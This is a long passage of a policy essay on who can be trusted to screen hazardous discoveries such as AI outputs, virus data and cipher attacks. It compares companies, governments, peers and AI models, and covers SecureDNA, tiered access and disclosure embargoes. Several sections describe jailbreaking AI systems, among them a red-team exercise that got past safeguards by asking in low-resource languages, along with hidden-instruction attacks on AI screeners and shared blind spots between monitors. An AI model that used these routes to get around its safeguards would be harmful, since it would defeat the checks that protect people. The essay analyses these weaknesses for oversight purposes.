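Those who favour screening can accept nearly all of this and reply that broad rules cause most of the harm to the flow of information. The history of secrecy orders gives them some support. Between 2005 and 2015 the Patent Office issued 1,171 orders among 5.8 million applications, about one in 5,000, compared with one in 25 during the war. Anthropic also removed most of the blocks in a single change when it narrowed its biology filter. The Corson panel had recommended similarly narrowing the Pentagon's list of critical technologies, which had grown to about 700 pages. Proposals to control only the most dangerous biological data rely on the same reasoning.

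A narrow rule can still be a heavy burden on the few people it affects. De Rassenfosse and his colleagues found a large drop in follow-on inventions even under the much rarer peacetime orders. Anthropic's narrower filter still blocks professional work in virology and toxicology, where a mistaken refusal may matter most.

Screeners can also limit the loss of information by releasing part of a result. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (Hagendorff, 2019) describes a range of options, from the idea alone, to a detailed paper, to the full source code and a finished product. Each step makes misuse easier for people with little skill. Publishing the paper without the finished program would let experts check much of the reasoning without giving amateurs a ready-made tool. Partial release helps less when the idea itself is dangerous.

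The other reply is that preventing one severe release could justify many small losses. Suppose a rule blocks 10,000 harmless outputs, each worth $10,000 to the people who wanted it, at a total cost of $100 million. If the rule has a one in 10,000 chance of preventing a disaster that would cost $1 trillion, its expected benefit is also $100 million. The expected benefit would be ten times the cost if that chance were one in 1,000, and a hundredth of the cost if it were one in a million.

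Nobody knows which of these probabilities is closest to the truth. Hagendorff assumes that some people will always try to exploit whatever is technically possible. That seems true, but we can't infer from it how many could succeed or how many a filter would stop. The rarity of biological attacks suggests a low probability for any one answer, but that record is mostly from before anyone could ask an AI model for help, so it is a weak guide to the next ten years.

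Screening may also cause some large losses. Among 10,000 blocked biology questions, one might have led to a vaccine that stopped a pandemic. Any single question is very unlikely to do that, just as any single answer is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A screener has to weigh both possibilities, because one who counts only the disasters that secrecy might prevent will withhold too much.

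## Who would have to be trusted, and with what?

A screener has to see a dangerous output in order to stop it, so any scheme for screening creates at least one person or program that knows what others may not. Everyone else has to trust that screener with five things:

- recognising which outputs are dangerous and which only look dangerous
- keeping the dangerous ones secret
- not using them
- judging them without self-interest
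- answering for mistakes that outsiders can't see

Someone can keep a secret and still exploit it. On 3 December 2026, the day after US agencies warned about encryption, bitcoin fell by as much as 15%. Digital tokens as a whole lost about $170 billion in value in 24 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Threatening to Swallow the Crypto Trade*. Anyone who had known that a warning was coming could have bet against bitcoin beforehand without telling anyone or understanding the mathematics. By four that afternoon bitcoin was down 12%, so a simple $1 million bet against it would have made about $120,000.

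Nothing suggests that anyone with advance knowledge traded on it, but prosecutors are alert to the possibility. Mondaq's *DOJ'S Post* describes the 2026 indictment of a Google employee and concludes that the US Justice Department will pursue such cases wherever someone trades on confidential, price-moving data they had a duty to protect.

An honest person can still have an interest in what they are judging. After the agencies' warning, Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, wrote, "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal." IBTimes UK's *Bitcoin Dives Below $51,000 After NSA Encryption Warning* points out that his company sells internet security and that its shares climbed. Prince may have been sincere and right, but readers who hadn't seen the briefing couldn't tell whether his company's interest had influenced his judgement.

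Accountability is the hardest of the five to arrange. A screener can be bad at the job for years without noticing, because the mistakes may not show the way an engineer's do when a bridge sags. Secrecy also makes the job hard to teach, because an experienced reviewer can't fully explain why a paper is dangerous without sharing the dangerous information with the trainee. Trainees may then copy their seniors' verdicts, including the wrong ones.

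### Screeners collect what thieves want

Screening concentrates dangerous outputs that were scattered among a huge number of harmless ones. In the earlier example of a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, a thief who stole all of them would have to search for the 100 dangerous ones. If the thief instead stole the list of conversations that two classifiers had flagged, about one in every 12 would be dangerous.

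Discoveries have the same problem. Suppose 100 laboratories each hold one dangerous result, and each has a 1% chance per year of having it stolen. On average, thieves get one result a year. If all 100 laboratories send copies to a single reviewing body that is just as secure, that body has a 1% chance per year of losing all 100 results at once, and the average loss doubles to two a year. The reviewing body would also attract more capable thieves than any one laboratory does. Screening could still be worthwhile, but only if it prevented more harm than the extra copies caused.

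Vetting reduces the risk from insiders, but it has failed badly. In 1941 Britain's security service, MI5, cleared the physicist Klaus Fuchs for atomic research even though it had a report that he was a communist. The Americans accepted British assurances about him when he joined their bomb project, and from Los Alamos he gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. In November 1947 he was a British delegate at a Washington conference on which wartime atomic secrets to release, where he helped screen information he had already given to Moscow. He confessed in January 1950.

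Bruce Ivins worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland. In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people and made 17 others ill, and Ivins was among the scientists who helped the FBI examine the evidence. The FBI later concluded that he had sent the letters. He killed himself in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing charges, so no court tested that conclusion. In 2011, a National Research Council panel found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to determine where the anthrax had come from.

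If the FBI was right, Ivins didn't need to leak anything, because he had the material and the skill to use it. Fuchs leaked out of political conviction and did not use the knowledge for himself. A security check that looks for debts and foreign contacts might miss people like either man. Still, these are two people among many thousands who have had access to weapons secrets, and most of the others seem to have kept them. The two cases show how much harm one failure can do, but we can't estimate from them how often failures happen.

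Ordinary greed is a risk too. NPinvestor's *Tidligere FBI-agent anklaget for at stjæle krypto for 1 mio. dollar* summarises American reports about a former FBI counter-intelligence official with a top-secret clearance. Prosecutors have charged him with stealing nearly $1 million in cryptocurrency from accounts the bureau was investigating. This is weak evidence, because no court has convicted him and the Danish site warns that it produces some material with AI tools.

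### AI companies

An AI company sees an output before anyone else, and its staff know how they trained the model and where it tends to go wrong. Any other screener would need the company's help to stop an answer before the user reads it. But the company may know much less about the subject of the output. Anthropic, for example, needed the US nuclear agency to tell it what a dangerous conversation about nuclear weapons looks like.

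Companies have sometimes withheld products they could have sold. In April 2026 Anthropic said it had no plans to release its Mythos model to the public because it was so good at finding flaws in software. Hindustan Times' *AI Is Finding Bugs That Hackers Can Exploit. Get Ready for Bugmageddon* reports that Mythos had found thousands of flaws in a month. One had gone undetected for more than 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system used in firewalls and servers. Finding that flaw and several dozen others took two days and about $20,000 of computing. Anthropic shared its findings with about 50 organisations so they could fix the flaws.

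That decision probably cost Anthropic sales, which counts in its favour. It was also good advertising, because the launch worried the White House and the heads of banks. During those weeks, a private company held unrepaired flaws that any intelligence service would have wanted. Nothing suggests that Anthropic misused them, but the public had to take that on trust.

Companies can gain from releasing a result, withholding it or hinting at it. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) notes that after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google said it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take. A company's reviewers also can't assume that an alarming discovery will hurt the company. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the day bitcoin fell over fears about AI and encryption. Traders were already moving from cryptocurrency into AI, so the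 rise doesn't prove that they were rewarding Anthropic for the scare.

Companies are not especially good at keeping secrets. OpenAI's research chief reportedly sent a message restricting work on encryption, and a news site learned of the message and some of the subjects it covered. Companies' staff also change jobs often, and many go to competitors.

Some companies have set up ethics boards to counter their own bias. Schuett and colleagues suggest that such a board could write the company's policy on information hazards, review particular publications and commission outside reviews. DeepMind's internal review committee played a key role in the release of its protein program AlphaFold. Other boards have not lasted. Google closed an outside advisory council a week after announcing it, following protests about some of its members. Nine of the eleven members of a board at Axon, which makes Tasers,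 resigned after the company announced, without consulting them, plans for Taser-carrying drones in schools.

Axon paused the drone project just as members of its ethics board resigned, so a public protest may have some effect. But an ethics board usually can't force a company's directors to do anything, and a board with no power may make matters worse if other teams rely on it and check less carefully. Schuett and colleagues also expect that most AI companies have an information hazard policy but do not publish it. If so, outsiders can't tell whether a company broke its own rules.

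Many academics object to this lack of accountability. One scientist told *Science* that a company like Anthropic can decide that a type of research is dangerous and "just shut it down". Wain-Hobson asks in reply whether academics should decide instead, since many of them defended the bird flu experiments that he opposes. That is a fair question, but it doesn't make the company more accountable. Philipp Hennig, a professor at the University of Tübingen whom Wain-Hobson also quotes, says that any large commercial kitchen in Germany has stricter oversight than the AI industry.

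### Governments

Governments got this job largely because they have legal power and vetted staff. Their main conflict of interest is that a dangerous discovery may be useful to them.

The best record of how a government handles this conflict comes from software. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. When a US agency finds one, it can tell the maker, who can then repair it, or it can keep quiet and use the flaw to break into other people's computers. Since 2010 the government has had a policy for making this choice, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* explains how it works:

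1. The agency that finds the flaw describes it to a secretariat and recommends disclosing or withholding it. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies.
2. The others have five days to say how either choice would affect their work. They include agencies that break into computers and agencies that protect them. If they can't agree, the members of a review board vote.
3. If the board chooses disclosure, the agency has seven business days to carry it out. The board can also tell only selected organisations or limit how agencies may use the flaw.
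4. If the board chooses secrecy, it reconsiders the flaw every year. It must decide again within one business day if the government learns that criminals or foreign states are using the flaw.

This design is sensible because it sets deadlines, includes officials with opposing interests and brings old secrets back for review, which wartime patent secrecy did badly. A revised charter in 2017 said that disclosure was in the national interest in the "vast majority of cases". The White House defended the charter and said that publishing it would show the public who took part, including the State and Commerce departments.

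In practice the process has been much weaker. Michael Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity, told Zero Day that between 2010 and 2013 only the NSA was reviewing flaws, and not in the way the charter required. Flaws that an agency buys under a non-disclosure agreement are exempt from review, as are some from foreign governments. A seller can therefore keep a flaw from the board by requiring such an agreement. Nobody on the board represents the public. The law requires reports to Congress, but the rest of the process is policy that any president can change.

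The government also kept the VEP secret until 2014. That year Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known for at least two years about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that encrypts web traffic. The intelligence agencies denied this and revealed the VEP to show that they would have disclosed such a flaw. The denial may have been true, but outsiders could not check it.

Congress later required yearly figures, but they have not helped much. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's single-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports that the government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal 2023, 29 on first review and 10 after reconsidering cases from earlier years. It lists the number of those flaws that were then repaired as "unknown", because the agencies don't collect that information.

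The page also doesn't give the number of flaws the government kept. Officials have claimed that they disclose more than 90% of the flaws they review. The board disclosed 29 new flaws in 2023, so if that claim was true of new flaws that year, it kept about three. But the published figures would be the same if it had disclosed only half of the new flaws and kept 29. Reports should have covered every year since 2018, but Zero Day found that the government had released only this one.

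The 10 reconsidered flaws show that the board does sometimes change its mind, but also that it had left those flaws open to attack for at least a year. A 2017 RAND study of a set of flaws that a private seller had made available to the US government found that they generally lasted seven years or more before someone disclosed or accidentally removed them.

Katie Moussouris, a former security strategist at Microsoft, doubts that officials can judge these risks. She told Zero Day that even Microsoft struggles to find out which medical devices or cash machines contain a faulty piece of its code, so she doesn't see how the government could know. The same doubt applies to officials judging how much harm an AI's discovery could do.

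AI makes the conflict worse. Daniel (2026), in *After the Flood*, argues that the VEP must change because AI will find so many flaws. A board that spent one hour on each of 1,000 flaws would need 25 working weeks, and Mythos found thousands in a month. The Cipher Brief's *Anthropic Mythos* (2026), an opinion article, predicts that AI will find the flaws that intelligence agencies have been secretly using for years, and that companies will then repair them. It also claims that some of the flaws Mythos found were hacking tools that states had built over decades, which is hard to verify. If the prediction is even partly right, an official who screens an AI's findings might have to decide whether to let his own colleagues lose a source of intelligence.

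Governments have also failed to keep these secrets. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked top-secret NSA attack tools (Dark Reading, 2017). Attackers then used stolen American tools in large attacks in the United States and abroad (The Washington Times, 2017). The NSA had judged that the software flaws these tools exploited were worth keeping secret, and hospitals and shipping companies that had no part in that decision were harmed.

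Government computers are not an obviously safe place for a collection of dangerous outputs either. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the NSA, said that Anthropic's Mythos model had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems in hours. An official gave a milder account in the Associated Press article *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), saying that the model had identified certain weaknesses within hours during an authorised test. That doesn't mean it could exploit them that quickly. In both accounts, the systems had weaknesses that their vetted owners had missed.

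### Hiding what embarrasses

Officials may also withhold information because it is politically awkward. In October 2024, at a conference in Arlington, Virginia, about 40 researchers spent two days trying to make AI systems misbehave. NIST, the US standards institute, ran the exercise with the group Humane Intelligence. The researchers found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards, but NIST never published its report on the exercise.

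The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* cites several people familiar with the matter, who told *WIRED* that officials held the report back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee added that publishing such studies had been "very difficult" under President Biden too. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

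The sources are mostly anonymous, so the political explanation is plausible but unproven. Caution could also explain why the findings weren't published, since a list of 139 ways around safeguards is itself an information hazard, but nobody involved seems to have given that reason, and NIST could have published the general findings without the working prompts. Some of those findings were about NIST's own risk framework, parts of which participants reportedly thought were too vague to use. Company representatives attended, so the developers probably learned about at least some of the weaknesses. Outside researchers and other governments lost the most, because they couldn't learn from the exercise.

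Suspicion of this kind can outlast the facts. Jimmys Post's *Mathematician warns US spies may be weakening next-gen encryption*, a copy of a 2023 *New Scientist* story, reports the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein's claim that NIST was hiding how far the NSA had been involved in choosing new ciphers and had overstated the security of one called Kyber. NIST denied this and disputed his calculation. Bernstein was not a neutral critic, because he had helped design rivals to Kyber.

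Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 referred to the NSA placing a secret weakness in a cryptographic algorithm older than Kyber. Kyber later became ML-KEM, one of the two standards that Anthropic's lattice paper concerns. If the NSA alone had reviewed that paper and declared the standard safe, many cryptographers would not have believed the agency, even though the claim would have been true.

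Government reviewers can also confuse people when they do speak. The NSA signed the joint statement that played down any immediate threat to encryption, but its separate advice, quoted in ITPro's *Confused by warnings?*, described a "significant threat". A security researcher told ITPro that the statements addressed different questions, because an enemy can copy encrypted messages now and decrypt them years later. That makes sense, but the agencies didn't explain it, and investors sold before working it out.

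### Scientific peers and journals

Other scientists are usually best able to judge a result in their own field. They found the limits of the lattice attack within two weeks, and the public was more inclined to believe them than to believe Anthropic or the NSA. But their knowledge is narrow. A cryptographer can say how many operations an attack needs but may know little about which hospitals would take ten years to replace their software. Experts who agree on the facts can also still disagree about whether to publish, as they did over the bird flu papers.

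Academics usually have poor security. Most have no clearance, work on ordinary university computers and talk about their work as part of their job. *How to Respond Not if but When* (Knodel 2026) points out that by 26 November, four days before Anthropic released its papers, *Nature* had published a story speculating about a devastating breakthrough. Nobody has established who talked. Knodel thinks everyone should have waited patiently for the disclosure, but that was a lot to ask of people who didn't yet know a review group existed.

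Peers are also competitors, and a reviewer who reads a withheld result learns which methods work and can't forget this when choosing what to study next. Open theft is rare but happens. In 2016 Michael Dansinger, a doctor at Tufts Medical Center, published a letter to a reviewer who had read his team's rejected paper and then published it elsewhere as his own. Dansinger could prove the theft because both versions were in print, but he could have proved nothing if the reviewer had only borrowed the idea.

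Reviewers can also have financial interests. Chris Peikert of the Cryptography Incident Review Group is also chief scientific officer of the Algorand Foundation, which supports a cryptocurrency, as Coin Insider notes. He argued openly and on good scientific grounds for giving academics the strongest AI models, and nothing suggests that either interest affected his judgement of the lattice papers. But a reviewer who hopes for access to a company's models has a reason not to annoy the company.

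A journal adds little security and no power to prevent release, since a scientist whose paper is rejected can still post it online. Peer reviewers do have one advantage in accountability, because signing a public assessment puts their reputation at risk. That works only for results that eventually become public. If reviewers recommend permanent secrecy, their colleagues cannot read the paper to check that judgment.

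### AI models

An AI model is the only screener that could read everything. Several copies could read OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts in a day, the last as carefully as the first. AI models already do related work. SC Media's *Inside Mythos*, which relies largely on a security vendor, describes one Mythos agent that searches a program for flaws and a second that judges whether each reported flaw is real. The second agent checks for errors, but a developer could also ask it to check for danger.

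The checker may make the same mistakes as the author. Suppose a model fails to recognise 10% of dangerous results, and so does the model that checks it. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of dangerous results will get past both. If they are copies with identical blind spots, 10% will get past both, and the second check catches nothing more. If half of each model's misses come from a shared blind spot, just over 5% will get past both.

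A checker and the model it screens are likely to share blind spots because developers train their models on much the same text. In the unpublished NIST exercise, participants got Meta's Llama model to give information about joining terrorist groups by asking in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. A checker trained on as little Telugu as Llama might miss the same answers. Using a different company's model as the checker would help, but that company would also see the dangerous output. A much smaller model would be cheaper, but Ball and colleagues' proof gives some reason to doubt that a weak filter can reliably supervise a strong model.

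A model has no salary, career or shares, and its operator can erase its working memory after each review, which nobody can do to a human reviewer. In those respects it might be the most discreet reader available. But someone could manipulate it by hiding instructions in a document or finding a jailbreak that makes it approve the document. When the US and British AI safety institutes jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, jailbreaks got it to give "answers that should have been prevented", according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. Claude has much better protection now, but nobody outside Anthropic could say so until the same institutes were able to test it.

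Whoever trains an AI screener, writes its instructions and reads its verdicts can also make it lenient towards their own products. The model can't resign in protest, as members of the Axon board did, and it makes no sense to punish it for a mistake. An AI company can screen its outputs faster with its own AI, but the public still has to trust the company.

### Whose government?

All of this is harder for people who live under a different government from the screener. The government of the country where a discovery happens often hears about it first and can restrict it first. The only government that Anthropic mentions sharing drafts with in its statement on the lattice papers, reproduced in Mediafax's *AI-ul Anthropic a descoperit o metodă de atac asupra criptării viitorului*, is that of the United States, although people all over the world use ML-KEM. Germany's cybersecurity agency was left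 to study a false rumour about RSA. After publication, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave much the same advice as the review group, MeriTalk reports, so its experts could presumably have helped earlier.

The US government has also tried to restrict access by nationality. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by switching both off for all customers, including Americans. It said the government's concern did not justify the step. More than 100 cybersecurity specialists asked the government to withdraw the order. According to the Associated Press, they argued that the Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the order could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them.

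Some of the signatories came from companies that use such models, so they had an interest in the outcome, but their argument was reasonable. A hospital in Canada that lost access to the model would have been less able to find flaws in its own systems, while a hostile intelligence service could have used something else. Ten days before the directive, President Trump had signed an order creating a voluntary scheme for the government to examine advanced models for up to a month before release. Because the scheme is voluntary, it depends on companies trusting the government, and an abrupt ban is unlikely to earn that trust.

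Americans would be in the same position if the discovery came from abroad. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have required makers of network products to report newly found flaws to the industry ministry within two days. If a Chinese AI system found a practical attack on ML-KEM, Chinese officials might well know before US officials did, and Americans would have to hope that China would disclose it. Americans who find that alarming can see why Chinese users might feel the same about the NSA.

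Allies can share some of the work, as the American and British institutes did in 2024. Rivals are much less likely to do so, especially in biology. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford quoted by Wain-Hobson, notes that the United States accuses Russia and North Korea of having biological weapons programmes and suspects Iran and China. Russia and China make the same accusation against the United States. None of these governments would willingly send a dangerous virus design to one of the others for review.

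Public opinion doesn't point to an obvious world screener either. In a 2025 survey of adults in 25 countries, the Pew Research Center asked whom people trusted to regulate the use of AI effectively. In the median country, 53% trusted the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China. But Pew asked about regulation in general, and someone might trust the EU to write rules for AI companies without wanting it to hold a list of the most dangerous discoveries. The EU also has far less experience keeping such secrets than the United States.

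### How the candidates compare

No candidate does well on all five requirements. The ratings below are judgements based on the cases above, and a particular company, agency or model could do better or worse.

| | AI companies | Governments | Peers and journals | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing the danger | Good on their own models, weaker on weapons | Good where they have secret knowledge, uneven elsewhere | Good within their field, but they may disagree | Fast and broad, but may share the author's blind spots |
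| Keeping the secret | Uneven, since staff talk and change jobs | Vetted staff, but some disastrous leaks | Poor | Can erase its memory, but attackers can manipulate it |
| Not using it | Could use it in products | May keep it as a weapon or a source of intelligence | Could use it in research or investments | Depends on who controls it |
| Judging without self-interest | Can profit from release, secrecy or publicity | May protect spies or hide embarrassment | Rivals, some with outside jobs | No money at stake, but its owner may have |
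| Answering for hidden mistakes | Mostly to themselves | To courts and legislatures, which often see little | Through reputation, if the result comes out | Cannot answer, so its operator must |

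## Can screening be arranged so that it needs less trust?

People don't have to trust a screener with information it never sees, or with a decision it can't make alone. Some existing systems and proposals use this to reduce the need for one or two of the five kinds of trust, but none eliminates all five.

### Comparing two secrets without revealing either

Laboratories order custom-made DNA from specialist companies, and someone could use such an order to get part of a dangerous virus. The first infectious virus assembled from synthetic DNA, in 2002, cost more than $10 per letter of its genetic code. The price has since fallen more than a thousandfold. Members of an industry group voluntarily screen an estimated 80% of the world's DNA synthesis.

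Screening these orders involves two secrets. The customer's sequence may be a trade secret, and a list of dangerous sequences could help an attacker choose one or avoid detection. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, describe SecureDNA, a free system that compares the order with the list without revealing either to the other side:

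1. The DNA company's software cuts the order into short overlapping pieces, some only 30 letters long.
2. It disguises each piece with a random number and sends it to several key servers.
3. The servers apply a secret key to the disguised piece and return the result.
4. The software removes its random number. This leaves a hash, a code that is always the same for the same piece but doesn't reveal the piece.
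5. The software sends the hashes to a database of dangerous sequences, which someone has hashed with the same key. The database replies whether any of them match.

The disguise works because the order of the operations doesn't matter. In a simplified version, the software turns a piece of DNA into a number x and raises it to a random power b. The servers raise the result to their secret power k, and the software then undoes b, which leaves x^k. The servers receive only x^b, which looks random, and the software never receives k.

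Without a secret key, anyone who got the hashes could guess short sequences and hash them until one matched. The servers prevent this by limiting how many pieces they will process. No server holds the whole key. In one arrangement, any three of five servers can do the calculation together, so a thief would have to break into three of them before the system next changed their shares of the key.

Baum and colleagues tested the system on 67 million letters of DNA from real orders in the United States, Europe and China. It blocked about 0.4% of the genes. Every blocked gene was closely related to a listed hazard, so none was a random false alarm. A laboratory with permission to work on a dangerous virus can attach a digital token from its biosafety officer to its order, and the system then lets the order through.

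SecureDNA mainly reduces the need to trust people to keep secrets and not to use them, because most participants hold only codes they can't read. But some trust is still needed. Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025) point out in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* that the foundation behind the system creates the key and the root certificates, on which all other certificates identifying participants depend. Baum and colleagues say that nobody needs to know the whole list, whereas Sherman and colleagues describe a curator who does. Either way, somebody has to choose the right sequences for it.

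Sherman and colleagues also found a weakness in how parts of the system confirm each other's identity. They reported it privately, and a later version of the software fixed it. The weakness was in the software around the cryptography, not the cryptography itself, and they found it partly because the developers had published much of their code. Even a system that relies on mathematics therefore needs outsiders to check its implementation.

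### Why matching doesn't work for new ideas

Changing one letter of a sequence produces a completely different hash, so the database can match only listed sequences. SecureDNA's developers therefore add predicted variants of dangerous sequences to the list. They accept that AI-designed proteins will gradually make the system less effective, because a new protein may have the same function as a listed one but a sequence nobody predicted. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* also predicts that list-based screening will miss future AI designs.

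Matching is even less suitable for ordinary language. If each word in a 20-word sentence could be any of three synonyms, the sentence would have about 3.5 billion versions, even without changing the word order. If the hazard is a new discovery, no version of it will be on the list.

Blind matching could still help with known secrets, such as the classified examples that the US nuclear agency couldn't show Anthropic. A system like SecureDNA could check whether an answer contained an exact passage from a secret document without showing either side the other's text. But it would miss paraphrases, and each match would tell the company that the passage was secret and accurate. The lawsuit against *The Progressive* gave the same kind of confirmation.

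*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes vetting the people who use AI biological design tools, much as banks check their customers. It argues that screening content is poorly suited to biology because nobody can reliably predict what a new sequence will do. Vetting users avoids that problem, but someone has to decide which scientists to approve.

### Letting an outside body decide who gets the data

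Microsoft gave this decision to another organisation. Its researchers had found that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins, such as the toxin ricin, in ways that DNA companies' screening systems missed. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how they spent ten months working confidentially with DNA companies, biosecurity groups and others on a fix. The researchers published their findings in *Science* in October 2025, after companies had widely adopted the fix.

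The paper left out data and code that might help an attacker. Microsoft placed this material with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation. Its arrangement has four main parts:

- **Tiers.** IBBIS holds the material in several tiers according to the danger, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most critical software.
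- **Vetting.** Applicants give their identity, employer and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether they are legitimate scientists doing relevant research.
- **Agreements.** Successful applicants sign terms of use, including a promise not to pass the material on.
- **Continuity.** The material can become public when the risk falls. If IBBIS closes, another trusted organisation takes over. Microsoft has given IBBIS an endowment to pay for the programme permanently.

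Having IBBIS decide who gets the data reduces the need to trust Microsoft's impartiality. A company that controls its own data could refuse a competitor or a critic and cite biosecurity as the reason, whereas IBBIS has less reason to do so. The endowment also helps, because Microsoft can't threaten to stop yearly payments if it dislikes a decision. The plan for a successor matters because without one the data could disappear or end up with whoever bought the servers.

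IBBIS still has to judge applicants well and secure the material, and approved scientists have to keep their promises. A non-disclosure agreement lets someone punish a leak but can't reverse it. Microsoft's description doesn't mention a deadline for the committee's decisions or a way to appeal them.

Even so, the arrangement improves on the bird flu case, in which the biosecurity board wanted to share the details with selected readers but found no workable way to do it. Microsoft believes *Science* is the first leading journal to formally endorse tiered access for an information hazard. But this is a small test with only one paper, and a committee that can consider each request for one dataset might struggle to do the same for hundreds of papers.

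### Restricting a narrow band of new data

*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, February 2026) proposes managed access to data before anyone uses it to train an AI model. The proposal would restrict "a narrow band of new and sensitive pathogen data" (quoted in Newsmax). Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, a co-author, said that legitimate researchers should have access, but "we shouldn't be posting it anonymously on the internet".

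The companion paper, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, divides data into five levels according to what an AI model could learn from it:

| Level | What a model could learn | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed, with records of who uses the data |
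| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics move between species, survive or avoid detection | Only for people whose identity has official accreditation |
| 3 | How human viruses spread, cause disease or resist immunity and drugs | Only for approved uses |
| 4 | What would make potential pandemic viruses worse than the known natural ones | Only after screening in advance |

At the two highest levels, scientists would work in a "trusted research environment", a secure computer system that holds the data. They would send their programs to it, and only results that passed a check could leave. Health researchers already use such systems for patient records. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes managed access to the tools as well.

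An independent board of experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics would set the rules. Bloomfield and colleagues want the board to be neither hostile to scientists nor made up of their funders. They also want the rules to be specific enough that two laboratories with the same data would get the same answer. Such rules would reduce the need to trust each screener's judgement, though the board would still have to put the right data on the list.

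Bloomfield and colleagues drew some of these ideas from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where staff committees decide who may use people's genetic data. The committees can take months, scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary, and appeals are difficult or impossible. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want guaranteed response times and appeals to an independent body. They would also apply the rules to all scientists, since many existing US rules cover only those with government grants.

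The proposal would not restrict existing data, so an attacker could still use viral sequences that are already public for the cheap retraining that Maiwald and colleagues demonstrated. It also assumes that models need detailed experimental data to learn the most dangerous skills. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models use sequences alone to predict how well a virus will do, and that they would have to revise the levels if models can learn enough that way. And a country that didn't adopt the rules could publish the same kind of data openly.

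They would lift the restrictions on any pathogen that was causing a significant outbreak. That is sensible, but someone would have to decide very quickly whether an outbreak was significant. In January 2020, sharing the coronavirus genome even two weeks later would have been harmful.

### Embargoes with a fixed deadline

Software security has a simpler way to limit a screener's power. Someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and sets a date for publishing the details. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days. If the maker releases a patch in that time, the team usually waits another 30 days before publishing, so that people can install the patch. If the maker misses the deadline, the team normally publishes anyway.

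Because an embargo has a deadline, delay and disagreement lead to publication, whereas under wartime patent secrecy an invention stayed secret until four agencies agreed to release it. A maker under an embargo can't hide an embarrassing flaw for long, and it has a strong reason to start work on a patch. The developers who noticed signs of a PHP flaw in 2024 apparently had no deadline, and their work stalled repeatedly.

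Google reported in 2022 that makers took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws Project Zero reported in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier. The 90-day deadline may not explain the improvement, because other things also changed in those years, but the figures show that 90 days is usually enough.

An embargo therefore reduces the need to trust the maker's motives and limits a mistaken decision to withhold to a few months. It does not stop people from exploiting the flaw in the meantime or leaking it, as happened with PHP.

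A deadline makes much less sense when no fix exists. If someone found a practical attack on ML-KEM, replacing the cipher everywhere could take years, and publishing the method after 90 days would help attackers far more than defenders. The same is true of a design for a dangerous virus with no vaccine. Microsoft avoided this problem by waiting until companies had adopted its fix. However, such a condition gives the screener more power than a date does, because someone has to judge when it is met, and it may never be met.

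In these cases, a screener could set a date to decide again instead of a date to publish. A different group should make the new decision, because people who have already withheld a result may be reluctant to admit that they were too cautious. At the deadline, this group could also publish part of the result, such as a warning to stop using a cipher. The NSA's warning in December 2026 caused a lot of confusion, so any such warning should at least name the cipher.

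### Putting the decision in writing

Whittlestone and Ovadya suggested in 2019 that well-established procedures could stop laboratories from using danger as a pretext for secrecy. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026) proposes one such procedure in detail, in which a committee would decide whenever AI safety researchers withhold something as an information hazard.

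The committee would have at least three members: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside expert on the subject. If the knowledge was proprietary, a company could use its own safety team in place of the outside expert, but it would still have to name an external reviewer for important safety claims. When a claim is used to justify releasing a model or setting policy, Navaie wants a permanent board that keeps minutes.

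The committee would complete and sign a five-part record. The right-hand column below is an invented example of what Anthropic might have written about its lattice attack:

| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Who could misuse the result, how, and on what scale | A government with a large quantum computer could read messages that ML-KEM protects |
| How plausible and how serious the harm is | Very serious if the attack were practical, but it needs well over 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations |
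| Whether a milder measure would be enough, such as removing details | No, because outside experts need the full method to look for a practical version |
| How much to disclose, and to whom | Drafts to outside cryptographers now, and everything to the public later |
| When to reconsider | 30 November, or sooner if the experts find no practical version |

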